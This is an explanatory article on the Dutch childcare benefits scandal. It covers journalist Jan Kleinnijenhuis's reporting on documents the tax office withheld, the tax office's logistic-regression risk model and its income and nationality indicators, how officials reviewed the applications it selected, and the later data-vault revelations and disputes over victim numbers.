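# Jan Kleinnijenhuis's reporting on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and what it showed about automated government decisions

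## What Kleinnijenhuis reported and which documents the tax office withheld

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax office (Belastingdienst) wrongly stopped paying childcare benefit to thousands of parents and reclaimed earlier payments. It treated these parents as fraudsters and often demanded tens of thousands of euros back. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws did much to expose this. (Kleinnijenhuis shares his name with a communication scientist at VU Amsterdam.) The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Because the tax office had used a self-learning model to pick applications for checking, the case also became a common example in arguments about automated government decisions.

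Much of the reporting, though, concerned something more ordinary than software: internal papers that officials kept from parents, judges and parliament.

### The benefit and the Eindhoven case

Dutch parents pay for childcare themselves, and the state refunds part of the cost if every parent in the household works or studies. The refund depends on income and hours of care. It ranged from about a third to 96 per cent of the hourly rate, up to a maximum rate and 230 hours a month per child. The tax office paid it in advance and checked afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it.

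That order of events made the sums dangerous for parents. A parent on a low income who used the full 230 hours a month at €6 an hour received 96 per cent of the cost from the state, which was €5.76 an hour, or about €15,900 a year for one child. If the tax office later decided that the parent had no right to the benefit, the parent owed all of it back, though the money had long since gone to the childminder. The 2005 act on income-dependent benefits had no hardship clause to let officials make exceptions.

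In 2013 RTL Nieuws itself revealed that a gang was bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly, claim benefits and leave. Parliament demanded stricter controls. Later that year the government set up the CAF team (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators), a tax office unit that went after "facilitators", the childcare centres and childminding agencies it suspected of helping their clients commit fraud. In many cases the team assumed, without any figures to support it, that 80 per cent of an agency's clients were fraudulent and 20 per cent innocent.

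The first CAF case to become known was the eleventh, code-named CAF 11 Hawaii. It concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The municipality had received tips about Dadim in 2011, and a judge found no fraud in 2012. The tax office still marked the agency as suspect in October 2013. Officials visited sixteen of its childminders that November and again found no evidence. In April 2014 the tax office nevertheless classed 317 of Dadim's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had a second nationality. Other figures differ because they count different things. Kleinnijenhuis wrote of more than 300 parents, while the government later told parliament that it had stopped 235 benefits.

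### The reporting from 2018 to 2021

The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven operation in August 2017 and recommended compensation. The Christian Democrat MP Pieter Omtzigt recalled in a lecture that neither he nor the two journalists had seen the scandal before that year (Omtzigt (2021), in *Lezing Nieuwspoort*). From then on, several people worked on it at once. In *De onbetrouwbare overheid*, Omtzigt credits its exposure to years of questions from himself and the Socialist MP Renske Leijten, to Klein and Kleinnijenhuis, and to the lawyer Eva González Pérez, who represented Eindhoven parents. Court cases and parliamentary questions forced the release of documents, which the journalists used for articles that led to more questions.

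In September 2018 Trouw reported that the tax office was keeping exculpatory material out of court files. In May 2019 Trouw and RTL Nieuws jointly raised the possibility of ethnic profiling. The article on the CAF team's own evaluations appeared on 26 November 2019. The reporting in 2020 covered selection by second nationality and FSV, the tax office's register of fraud signals, widely called its blacklist. It also covered "project 1043", under which the tax office treated people as income tax fraudsters on suspicion alone. In November 2021 Kleinnijenhuis reported that the risk model had used low income as an indicator.

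The trade site inct reported that Klein and Kleinnijenhuis shared a Tegel, a Dutch journalism prize, in the investigation category. By 2021, a jury of the Dutch and Flemish association of investigative journalists was considering entries on the scandal for the third year running (VVOJ's *Juryrapport 2021* (2021)).

The government confirmed most of the 2018 story when Omtzigt put it to Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, who answered for the tax office in parliament. The exchange (Omtzigt and Snel (2018), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*) concerned one parent's appeal, in which officials had left several telephone notes and a report of findings from September 2014 out of the file. In one note, dated 9 December 2014, an official warned colleagues not to tell the citizen about the investigation. Snel described this as a tip between colleagues, meant to stop the agency from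 learning that it was under investigation. But he agreed that the judge should have received the notes, and he ordered their release in all the pending Eindhoven appeals. He also conceded that the tax office had not given enough reasons for stopping the benefits, had shared too little information and had taken too long.

The same answers also show, however, that on 25 September 2018 the court refused the parent's request for further internal notes, and that the judge added that their contents would not have changed the ruling. The notes still mattered for finding out how the tax office had worked.

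### The article of 26 November 2019

In *Staatssecretaris Snel misleidt de Kamer in toeslagenaffaire*, Kleinnijenhuis (2019) reported that Snel was misleading parliament. He drew on confidential evaluations of CAF cases from 2015, which Trouw and RTL Nieuws both had. The trade site Taxence credited the findings jointly to the two newsrooms.

The evaluations mattered because they covered cases other than Eindhoven. They recorded how much money the hunt for fraud had brought in and that parents had objected in large numbers after losing their benefit. Kleinnijenhuis wrote that in nearly every case the tax office had stopped the payments without definitive proof of fraud by the agency. Courts later convicted some of the agencies, but it was unclear whether the parents could have known what those agencies were doing. He concluded that the tax office's method had gone completely wrong and had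 harmed innocent people on a large scale.

In March 2019 Snel declined to give parliament a list of CAF cases or the evaluations, partly on the ground that he had no external signals of careless treatment outside Eindhoven. The word "external" matters because people inside the tax office had known about the evaluations since March 2015.

Kleinnijenhuis also cited notes addressed to Snel, which are arguably stronger evidence. An action plan that Snel received on 20 September 2018 raised the possibility of assessing compensation across all CAF cases. Another note, just over a week later, recorded the tax office's decision not to search actively in other files. The notes show that the question of further victims had been raised with Snel fourteen months before the article, though they don't prove that he knew how many more there were.

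Kleinnijenhuis also alleged in the article that, from September 2018, the tax office moved the papers to a secured IT environment after internal documents had turned up in parents' court cases. The office also began looking for the whistleblower, with Snel's knowledge. Snel then ordered a search for documents that parliament should have had, but the investigators did not look in the secured environment. Officials told Snel this, but he did not tell parliament. The proof was an inventory of the environment, which the ministry had released the week before at the request of RTL Nieuws and Trouw.

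The same day, Omtzigt and the Liberal MP Helma Lodders reminded Snel that parliament had asked several times for the evaluations (Omtzigt, Lodders and Snel (2019), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Snel replied within a day and sent parliament 75 evaluations, although the questions had concerned 15.

Snel's covering letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2019), disputed the account of the hiding place. Snel wrote that the secured environment was a folder on the Q-drive, the benefits department's shared network drive. Officials had created it in September 2018 and limited access to a few people to protect parents' personal data. They had moved only documents containing such data. They had copied the evaluations, so the originals stayed where staff and investigators could find them. He added that nobody had validated the evaluations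 or shown them to the political leadership, and that they omitted the outcomes of the parents' objections.

The two accounts agree that there was a restricted folder dating from September 2018 and that investigators skipped it. They disagree about what the folder was for and whether the evaluations had also remained elsewhere. An inventory of the folder cannot settle whether they had, because it lists only that folder's contents. The charge that officials hid the evaluations from their own staff therefore remains unproved. The charge that parliament had asked for the evaluations and not received them stands, because Snel sent them only after the article appeared. His letter is also hard to reconcile with another from that year, in which Snel (2019) assured parliament that the search for Eindhoven documents had met no restrictions.

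### The data vault of 2026

On 15 April 2026 the government told parliament about another store of files, which the tax office called its data vault (*datakluis*). The first count was 64 million files, but the state secretaries then responsible, Eerenberg and Palmen (2026), later corrected this to about 25 million because it had included system files and some duplicates. Sandra Palmen, a former lawyer at the tax office, had warned internally in 2017 about its treatment of parents.

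Judging by its date and purpose, the vault was separate from the secured environment of 2018. The accountancy firm BDO (2026), which reconstructed the history for the ministry, found the first mention of a vault as a measure in the minutes of a directors' meeting of 31 January 2019. The order to build it dates from 7 June 2019, when the restricted folder had already existed for months. European privacy law required the tax office to delete old files, but the office was far behind and could not finish by its deadline of May 2019. It therefore decided to lock the old files away until someone could sort them. Snel had told parliament about this plan in April and May 2019.

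Files from the restricted folder could still have ended up in the vault. The tax office filled the vault from the Q-drive, which also held the folder, using software that picked files by criteria such as age, without regard to subject. In August 2026 the state secretaries still did not know what most of the vault contained (Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen (2026), in *Antwoord Kamervragen over datakluis*), so nobody could yet say whether files from the folder were in it. For the same reason, press descriptions of tens of millions of documents "about the scandal" go too far.

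In 2022 the tax office searched its drives for a parliamentary committee on fraud policy, but the search missed the documents in the vault. Whenever the software moved a document, it left a small web page in the old folder with a link to the new location. The search could not reach the originals, and it missed the links because it covered only Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and plain text files. An employee asked twice in June 2022 what to do about the vault. BDO found no answer to such questions in the records, and no change in the search.

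The committee published its final report in February 2024. Officials told Palmen about the vault in July 2025, and samples confirmed late that year that it held material the committee should have received. Parliament heard nothing until April 2026. Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen apologised for the delay and wrote that BDO's investigation gave no sign of intent. But BDO had expressly refrained from drawing conclusions about anyone's conduct, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. In September 2026 a group of victims filed a criminal complaint, and opposition MPs called for a criminal investigation (Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026)).

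The same inquiry also revealed another store of data. In May 2020, after the finance ministry had reported its own tax office to the prosecutors, officials copied the mailboxes and drives of 1,020 employees to a shielded environment and then did nothing more with the copies. Eerenberg and Palmen could not rule out that there were other such stores.

Trouw has continued to cover the missing documents, sometimes through other reporters. In January 2026, Kleinnijenhuis's colleague Hakkenes (2026) reported that the benefits service was still knowingly and unlawfully denying victims the information on why it had suspected them of fraud.

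### The cabinet's fall and the number of victims

Snel resigned in December 2019. On 17 December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") and concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

There is no agreed number of victims, because the definition kept widening. It first covered the roughly 300 Eindhoven parents. The other CAF cases involved an estimated 2,200 families, and around 8,000 more parents had lost their whole benefit over small mistakes. A common figure for all parents wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019 is 26,000, but the government has compensated 44,000.

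In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 were not victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) says NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The government had decided that stopping a benefit without first sending a "stop letter" amounted to bias, since the parent had no chance to respond. Parents who said they had received no letter got €30,000 or more. Officials warned from the start that the tax office had a record of these letters and that many of the parents were in it. NRC's sources said state secretaries blocked the use of that record because they feared seeming to mistreat parents again.

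The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It said it could not draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file, and that it had assumed the letter records were incomplete. Government auditors had concluded earlier in 2026 that the records were accurate, which supports NRC's account, but 20,000 is still an estimate from insiders. If it is correct, at most 24,000 of the compensated parents were victims. That is close to the older figure of 26,000, although the two counts use different definitions.

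### What Kleinnijenhuis concluded

Kleinnijenhuis's conclusions should be taken from his own articles, not from Omtzigt or later writers on algorithms. In the November 2019 article, he blamed the tax office's way of working and the concealment that followed, and did not mention an algorithm.

In a guest column for the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, the journalist Jesse Frederik doubted that missing documents are a main cause of bad policy (*Gastcolumn van Jesse Frederik*). He pointed out that it was no secret that small errors were pushing parents into financial ruin. His argument seems right for the parents who lost everything over a missing signature, because the rule was public and the Council of State had itself upheld it. It fits the CAF cases less well. In those cases, the tax office suspected parents because of the agency they used, and parliament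 waited more than four years to see the office's own evaluations, which recorded how many of those parents objected.

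## How the self-learning model chose whom to check

Parents could also be checked when nobody suspected their childcare agency. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the tax office ran applications for childcare and housing benefits through its risk classification model shortly before paying out. Officials then checked the applications with the highest risk scores. The model did not determine who was entitled to benefits.

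### From application to shortlist

The tax office rushed the model into use after the Bulgarian fraud. Members of a parliamentary committee gave the dates at a hearing under oath, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023). Managers decided on 25 April 2013 to speed up the model and hired the consultancy Deloitte the next day. Staff developed and tested it over the following long weekend, then put it straight into use. The witness, a Deloitte manager named Koemans, joined the project that June and saw no written reasons for the choice of indicators.

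The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament on 8 December 2021 that data analysts and enforcement staff had picked the indicators from experience. For childcare benefit, the indicators included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. Staff programmed several dozen indicators, and the model typically used ten to fifteen of them each month.

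Staff also gave the software examples of applications that officials had already checked and labelled correct or incorrect. The software looked for indicators whose values differed between the two groups and set thresholds for them. For example, the Ministerie van Financiën said that if parents who lived far from their childcare had made more errors, the software might set a threshold at 10 kilometres. The more clearly an indicator separated correct from incorrect applications, the more weight it got. Some values lowered the score. Nobody established beforehand whether an indicator had anything to do with causing errors.

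About once a month the technical team added new examples and re-estimated the model, which changed its weights and thresholds. "Self-learning" mostly referred to this retraining, though committee members doubted that the word suited a model that depended on people for its examples. In January 2016 Deloitte noted that the tax office, which by then ran the model itself, had not retrained it for several months.

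Koemans told the Tweede Kamer committee that the technique was logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. In its usual form, the calculation for one application is:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the applicant's value on an indicator, each b is a weight, and b₀ is a fixed starting value. The formula turns the weighted sum z into a number between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Koemans said a score such as 0.49 meant little by itself and served mainly to rank applications.

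The team scored every application but kept only new ones and changes that would increase the benefit. It also removed cases with a pending objection or a recent check. Officials then received as many of the top-ranked applications as they had time to check. A parent's chance of a check therefore depended on other parents' scores and on staffing. During the check, the tax office withheld the new benefit or the increase but kept paying any existing amount.

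The effect of one indicator also depended on others. In the Ministerie van Financiën's example, two people registered at an address could be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children. The second household is unusual for a childcare claim, because the child normally lives with the parent who applies. The number of registrations is therefore of little use until the model combines it with the number of children at the address.

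### Low income and the people selected

On 23 November 2021, Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported that the model had used low income as an indicator since at least March 2016. The tax office replied that income and errors were statistically linked.

In parliament that day, Renske Leijten cited figures that the tax office had given an advisory committee in December 2019. In one monthly run, 82.3 per cent of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to people with incomes under €20,000, according to the *Vragenuur*, the Tweede Kamer's record of the question hour. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* shows that the share was 7.3 per cent among the other applications.

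Leijten also said that the tax office had described income as only a small factor in the selection. That is compatible with the figures, because other indicators overlapped with income. One strong indicator was the parent's own contribution to the childcare bill, and officials had found more errors where it was small. Since the refund rises as income falls, a small contribution is partly another measure of low income, so dropping the income indicator would not have removed the influence of income from the model.

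A high score did not always lead to a check, so the ministry later looked at the people whom officials had actually reviewed. From 2014 to 2019 the model's selections led to about 92,000 reviews of some 79,000 people. Around 66,000 of the reviews concerned housing benefit and only 26,000 concerned childcare benefit. For childcare benefit, the analysts compared the selected group with all recipients, using data from 2015 onwards:

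| Average | Selected group | All recipients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The model may not be the only cause of these large gaps. It could select only new applications and increases, while the comparison group included everyone who received the benefit. New applicants may well be poorer, or more often single, than long-standing recipients.

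The Dutch Ministry of Finance offered a different partial explanation, saying that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This is less convincing because the model estimated the chance of an error, not the sum at stake. The ministry had conceded in November 2021 that it could not rule out bias.

### Nationality

Another indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. Staff had included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more errors. The deputy ombudsman questioned it as early as 2013. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so this indicator does not explain why so many of the Eindhoven parents had a second nationality.

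In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. It judged that the tax office had not needed to use nationality, because less intrusive means were available. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality data. The tax office had stopped running the model in November 2019, but only because it needed the officials for a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European privacy law.

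The indicator was removed from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. But the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in April 2022 that the model had also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which the Dutch government assigns to residents. According to the tax office's documentation, the purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Among childcare applicants selected by the model, the median age of the number was 2 years, compared with 28 years among all recipients. The ministry informed the data protection authority of this second indicator only the day before it wrote to parliament.

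### Whether the model confirmed its own suspicions

Critics often say that such models reinforce their own predictions. Officials check the parents the model selects, find errors, and then have a reason to check those parents again. Whether this happens depends on which applications the model learns from.

In an invented example, two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10 per cent of each group's applications contain an error. Officials check 80 applications from group A and find 8 errors. They check 20 from group B and find 2. If the model treats every unchecked application as correct, group A's error rate appears to be 0.8 per cent and group B's 0.2 per cent, so group A's rate looks four times as high, although the true rates are equal. If the model learns only from the checked applications, the rate is 10 per cent for both groups.

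The evidence supports the account that the model was trained only on checked applications. Koemans told the Tweede Kamer committee that a person had looked at every training case. The team left out applications that the system had processed automatically, because nobody could be sure they were correct. So checking one group more often would not, by itself, have made that group look worse.

However, the invented example also assumes that officials judged both groups alike, which is doubtful. The ministry had said that officials knew neither the risk score nor the reason for a review. But staff interviewed for PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which the tax office's benefits department had commissioned, said that officials knew the scores were high, although they could not see them. Officials may have searched the evidence extra carefully to confirm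 those scores. Suppose that a harder search in group A turned up 12 errors instead of 8. The measured rate would be 15 per cent against 10, and the model would learn a difference that the officials had created. The ministry also admitted that the tax office had wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send papers or staff failed to record them properly. Those cases could have gone back into the model as examples of incorrect applications.

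The example also assumes that the checked applications were typical of their group. Random samples would have helped, but the evidence conflicts on whether any were taken. Koemans said that the team had supplied lists for random checks and received some results back as training cases. The Ministerie van Financiën also wrote that officials had assessed randomly selected applications over the years. But another witness had told the committee that there were no random samples, and Koemans knew of no report on them. The tax office did sample some applications with low scores, in a trial around 2015 that PwC describes, to test whether they were safe to approve unchecked. It ended the trial in 2016 because the samples required too much work.

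A committee member put it to Koemans that the model kept fishing "in the same corner of the pond". Koemans could not explain this and said the tax office's own data could settle the matter.

PwC counted 92,882 selected applications, of which officials corrected 66 per cent downwards and 6 per cent upwards. For childcare benefit alone, the shares were 63 and 7 per cent. PwC concluded that the tax office had spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment. But some of the corrections were wrong, and without a correction rate for randomly chosen applications, nobody can say how much better the model did than chance.

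Managers at the time relied on an even weaker measure. Each month officials looked over the new shortlist and, as Koemans recalled, agreed that 90 to 95 per cent of the cases were high risk. They did this on the day of the run, before anyone had contacted the parents, so the figure measured how often officials agreed with the model.

There is also evidence against a closed loop in which checks only reinforced the model's mistakes. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the nationality indicator lost weight over the years because the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. But the indicator may also have lost weight because another one, the age of the citizen service number, carried the same information. The checks probably reinforced some of the model's mistakes and corrected others, but the published records do not show in what proportion.

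### What the ministry could not explain or hand over

Parliament asked how much each indicator had counted. The Ministry of Finance answered that it could not isolate the effect of one indicator on the risk score over time. The weights kept changing, and if staff withdrew an indicator, the weights of related indicators would change too.

This is consistent with Koemans's testimony that the team had chosen logistic regression for its explainability, so that it could establish afterwards why an application had scored high, because the two statements concern different questions. With the weights for a particular month, an analyst can work out how much each indicator added to the sum behind one parent's score. But the analyst cannot tell from the weights alone what that parent would have scored if the model had never used income, because a model trained without income would have had different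 weights for the other indicators too. To find out, the analyst would have to retrain the model without income on the old examples.

The model was opaque partly because of poor record-keeping, as well as its mathematics. Koemans noted that the published documents listed the indicators but not their monthly weights, and the tax office could no longer retrieve the indicator values for 2014 from its archive.

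The documents were also hard to obtain. On 27 October 2021, the day after Amnesty International published a report on the model, Leijten used a debate to ask the government to make the model public before the debate ended. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, replied that one day was too short. She was still working on her answer when the Trouw and RTL Nieuws report on low income appeared.

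At the question hour that day, Leijten complained that parliament again had to learn such things from journalists. Another MP pointed out that the victims were often single mothers. According to the Tweede Kamer record, Van Huffelen said it was not her impression that the model had selected people for being single, but she promised to check. Her letter three days later listed having a partner or being single among the indicators.

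In that letter of 26 November, the Ministerie van Financiën said it could not hand over the model because it was software that nobody could easily convert into readable documents. But it released the data protection assessment and more than seventy other documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. It could not guarantee that the set was complete. Parliament asked for more detail on 1 December and received a list of the childcare indicators a week later. The analysis of who had been selected followed in April 2022.

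The government had already published some of this material, the figures on the 1,000 highest scores, in decisions on freedom of information requests in November 2020 and January 2021. So the evidence on income was public at least ten months before the newspaper report, though few people seem to have noticed it.

### Other routes to a review

The model was only one way of selecting applications. The tax office also ran checks on particular themes, such as whether people had updated their benefit after moving in with a partner. A rule called "high benefit, high risk" selected claims above a set annual amount. Other fixed rules selected claims that were probably invalid, such as those for childcare for a child over 14. Several of these rules ran in the same software and on the same prepared data as the model but did not use its scores.

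People could also be checked through CAF investigations. On 8 December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that these investigations had not used the model. It withdrew that statement in April 2022, after questions from the media. A screening team that helped decide whether to open CAF investigations had added risk scores to its assessments.

PwC then tried to measure how much this had mattered. It found risk scores in 41 of the screening team's 79 surviving assessments from 2016 to 2019, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of them, the scores helped prompt an investigation. In another case, the scores were a stated reason for the investigation, in which officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. In two more investigations, officials used a high score as one of several criteria for choosing whom to examine. PwC had documents on 142 CAF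 cases in all, so the model seems to have played a small part in them. But PwC could not trace the informal requests for scores before 2016, so the model's role is less certain for the period of the Eindhoven case.

In its last memo to the tax office, in January 2016, Deloitte warned that the scores were becoming more important elsewhere in the organisation, and that this required a better model and a better understanding of what the scores meant.

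Press accounts have also claimed that an entry in FSV, the blacklist, raised a parent's risk score. The Ministerie van Financiën denied any automated link between FSV and the model, but said staff had trained the first version in 2013 on checked and corrected cases from FSV's forerunner. About half the people in FSV were on a "supervision list", so staff manually reviewed every application or change they made, and the results also became training examples. Blacklisting could therefore affect what the model learned about similar applicants without adding to the listed parent's own score.

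That parent's score might still have risen indirectly. Benefit debts were an indicator, and a review that ended in a reclaim could leave the parent with such a debt.

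## What officials reviewed and what parents had to prove

After the model shortlisted an application, an official handled it. On 8 December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that officials had always decided who was entitled to a benefit and that the model never had. The records support this for the shortlisted applications, but most others never reached an official. The tax office's computer system calculated an award from the details the applicant had entered. Once a month it turned all the waiting draft awards into formal decisions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the final report of the parliamentary committee on fraud policy. A high score therefore moved a parent from an automated decision to a human one, and when these parents lost their benefit, it was by an official's decision.

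### From the evidence request to the debt

In 2013 the tax office received money for four extra teams, which mainly handled the applications the model selected. An official asked the parent for evidence and compared it with the legal conditions. For childcare benefit, these included the parents' working hours, payment of their own share of the bill and the registration of the childcare provider. The official also decided how much evidence to ask for, from a few documents to complete proof covering a longer period.

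If the official lowered the benefit, the parent received less in the remaining months or had to pay money back. A correction to an earlier year always led to a reclaim. The standard payment plan gave parents 24 months to repay the full amount. Parents who could not do this could ask for a personal plan based on what they could afford. The tax office then considered whether the debt had arisen through intent or gross negligence (*opzet of grove schuld*, O/GS).

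Parents labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get a personal payment plan. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that this could push them below the subsistence level and expose them to forced collection. The tax office sometimes also refused to cooperate in a voluntary debt settlement.

Officials were supposed to assess intent individually once a debt passed a threshold, which was sometimes €10,000 for all benefits and sometimes only €3,000 for childcare benefit. In February 2016 they had a backlog, and for twelve days they were instructed to label everyone with a childcare debt above €3,000 as having acted with intent, without looking into the case. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, 920 people were labelled this way. Officials were treating the size of the debt as proof of intent, even though a small mistake could lead to a large debt.

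### The all-or-nothing rule

Until October 2019, the tax office read the law strictly. Officials could conclude that a parent had no right to any benefit if the parent had left a small part of their own share of the childcare costs unpaid, or if the childcare contract lacked a signature.

In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parent owes the other €2,000, but pays only €1,800. Under the strict reading, the tax office reclaims the whole €10,000. Under a proportional cut, it would reclaim about €167, or one sixtieth of the benefit, because the unpaid €200 is one sixtieth of the bill.

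Repaying €10,000 over 24 months takes about €417 a month. The childcare benefit applicants whom the model selected and officials then reviewed had an average income of roughly €1,250 a month.

The benefits department set out the strict reading in a December 2009 memo. The state's lawyer replied that officials would have to assess each case individually, though they could also arguably set the benefit at zero first and let parents prove their costs afterwards. The department followed its own memo. Around the end of 2014, it proposed basing the benefit on the costs parents had actually paid, perhaps with a fine added. That would have come close to the proportional cut in the example, but officials kept applying the strict reading for almost five more years.

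Parents who went to court got little help. The district court in Rotterdam departed from the strict reading several times, but the Council of State overturned its rulings on appeal. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax office could decide how much to reclaim and had to keep the consequences proportionate. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) points out that the Council's earlier rulings had given the tax office no reason to reconsider, because they held that the law required what it was doing.

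### What the reviewers knew

Reviewers saw neither the risk score nor why a case had been selected, but they knew the scores were high. This would have been obvious in teams that existed mainly to handle the cases the model selected.

Managers also presented the work as fraud control. The programme that paid for the teams was known inside the tax office as the "fraud business case". According to a process description from September 2013, the model picked out applications with a raised risk of fraud. The model could not do that, because it could not tell a fraudster from a parent who had made a mistake. Monique van de Bospoort, a manager in the benefits department, testified to the Tweede Kamer inquiry that the teams found hardly any fraud.

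Officials knew that a parent counted as high risk, but not why. This made it hard for them to correct the model, because they could not judge whether the reason for selecting the parent was a good one. They could not explain the reason to the parent either. They could only check the legal conditions, and any small defect could be enough to cancel the benefit.

### The December 2024 report

The most detailed evidence on these reviews comes from an official report of December 2024, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. It was meant to establish whether officials had treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways.

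The researchers used 2,400 files. The model had selected half of them, 600 for childcare benefit and 600 for housing benefit, and the rest formed two comparison groups of the same size. The comparison files for childcare benefit came from the "high benefit, high risk" rule. Each set of 600 contained 100 files from each of six categories: benefit stopped, large cut, smaller cut, unchanged, increased, and parents whom the government had since recognised as victims. The average reclaim, 45 per cent for childcare benefit and 42.5 per cent for housing benefit, separated large cuts from smaller ones. Benefits service staff who had not handled the model's cases recorded which steps their colleagues had taken, without judging them. Two outside professors checked the design and the results.

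| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officials sent an evidence letter | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| The letter was clear about what was needed | 441 of 448 | 490 of 499 |
| The parent did not reply, or not fully | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Officials then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Officials phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
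| The parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| The parent won | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |

The researchers found no sign that parents selected by the model were then treated more harshly. The table supports this, but the comparison parents also carried a high-risk label, under a rule that mostly caught people on low incomes, so the study compared one strict treatment with another. Because the researchers chose equal numbers for each outcome, the sample cannot show whether parents selected by the model lost their benefit more often. The comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable. Nobody examined whether the individual decisions were lawful.

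The researchers also found no evidence that the reviews had led to later harm, but this finding does not cover the intent or gross negligence label. An earlier data analysis had counted 3,085 labels after 26,054 childcare selections by the model, or nearly 12 per cent. For housing benefit, the share was below 1 per cent. The researchers had no equivalent figures for the comparison groups, so they could not say whether the model's selections led to the label unusually often.

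They also had too little evidence to conclude that nationality played no part in the reviews. They found no references to it in the 2,400 files, but officials could have been influenced by it without writing it down. The data protection authority had established that officials could see an applicant's nationality on screen while reviewing, and did look at it.

### The burden of proof

The common complaint that parents did not know what the tax office suspected fits the model's cases well, since the reviewers did not know the reason themselves. Another common complaint, that parents did not know which document was missing, needs qualifying because almost all the evidence letters in the sample stated clearly what the parent had to send.

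By law, officials had to send parents a reminder with a new deadline before stopping a benefit, but they usually did not. The reminder was the parent's chance to learn that something was still missing. The December 2024 report gives separate figures for the 100 childcare files in which the model's selection ended in a stopped benefit. Officials had sent 92 letters asking for evidence, and in 88 cases the parent had not replied or had replied only partly. They sent a reminder in 6 of those 88 cases. In some procedures, the tax office stopped the benefit in the same letter that contained the reminder, which defeated the reminder's purpose.

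Thirty of these 100 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them won, evidently by showing that the decision was at least partly wrong. Some of the other 70 may have been able to show the same.

Parents whose childcare agency was under suspicion often fared worse. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a parent who testified to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, said that the tax office had stopped everything at once, without an explanation, a call or a letter. The committee found that the office demanded excessive proof from parents but handled their documents carelessly. Objections that should have taken six weeks sometimes took eighteen months, and officials regularly decided them without hearing the parent. Payments often remained stopped in the meantime, so some parents could no longer pay for childcare and risked having to give up work.

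Parents who reached a judge often faced an incomplete file. The tax office also regularly told judges that a parent would get a personal payment plan when the parent was not eligible for one. A judge who believed this would have thought the strict reading of the law did much less harm than it did.

These parents had to disprove a suspicion without knowing its grounds. The benefits service no longer uses the model, but Hakkenes reported that in January 2026 it was still knowingly withholding the file documents that would have shown parents those grounds.

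### The blacklist and repeated checks

In 233 of the 600 childcare files selected by the model, the official afterwards set a flag called "deviating treatment" (*afwijkend behandelen*), which sent every later application or change by that parent to manual review. When the benefit had been stopped, officials set the flag in 91 of 100 cases, compared with 51 of 100 in the comparison group. The work instructions largely left the choice to them. In this sample, though, the flag led officials to ask for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases.

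The supervision list had the same effect, and people stayed on it for a long time. They usually got onto it through FSV. An employee on the benefits department's fraud team selected by hand which tips and other fraud signals to register. Team members then chose, also by hand, which of the registered people to put on the supervision list. The Ministerie van Financiën could not explain why the team had listed some people and not others. Each new review exposed a listed parent to the all-or-nothing rule again, and so to another debt and possibly the intent or gross negligence label.

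Asking for a personal payment plan for a debt could also put a parent on the FSV blacklist. From 2017 the fraud team assessed intent when a parent made such a request, and sometimes it then decided to register the parent.

Officials seldom added parents to the FSV register after the model selected them. Within a year of the review, they had registered 17 of the 600 parents in the model's childcare sample and 24 of the 600 in the comparison group. Staff did not routinely verify the signals in the register, so it listed proven fraudsters alongside people whom officials had cleared and people whom nobody had investigated. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the tax office had nevertheless stopped and refused benefits because of such signals.

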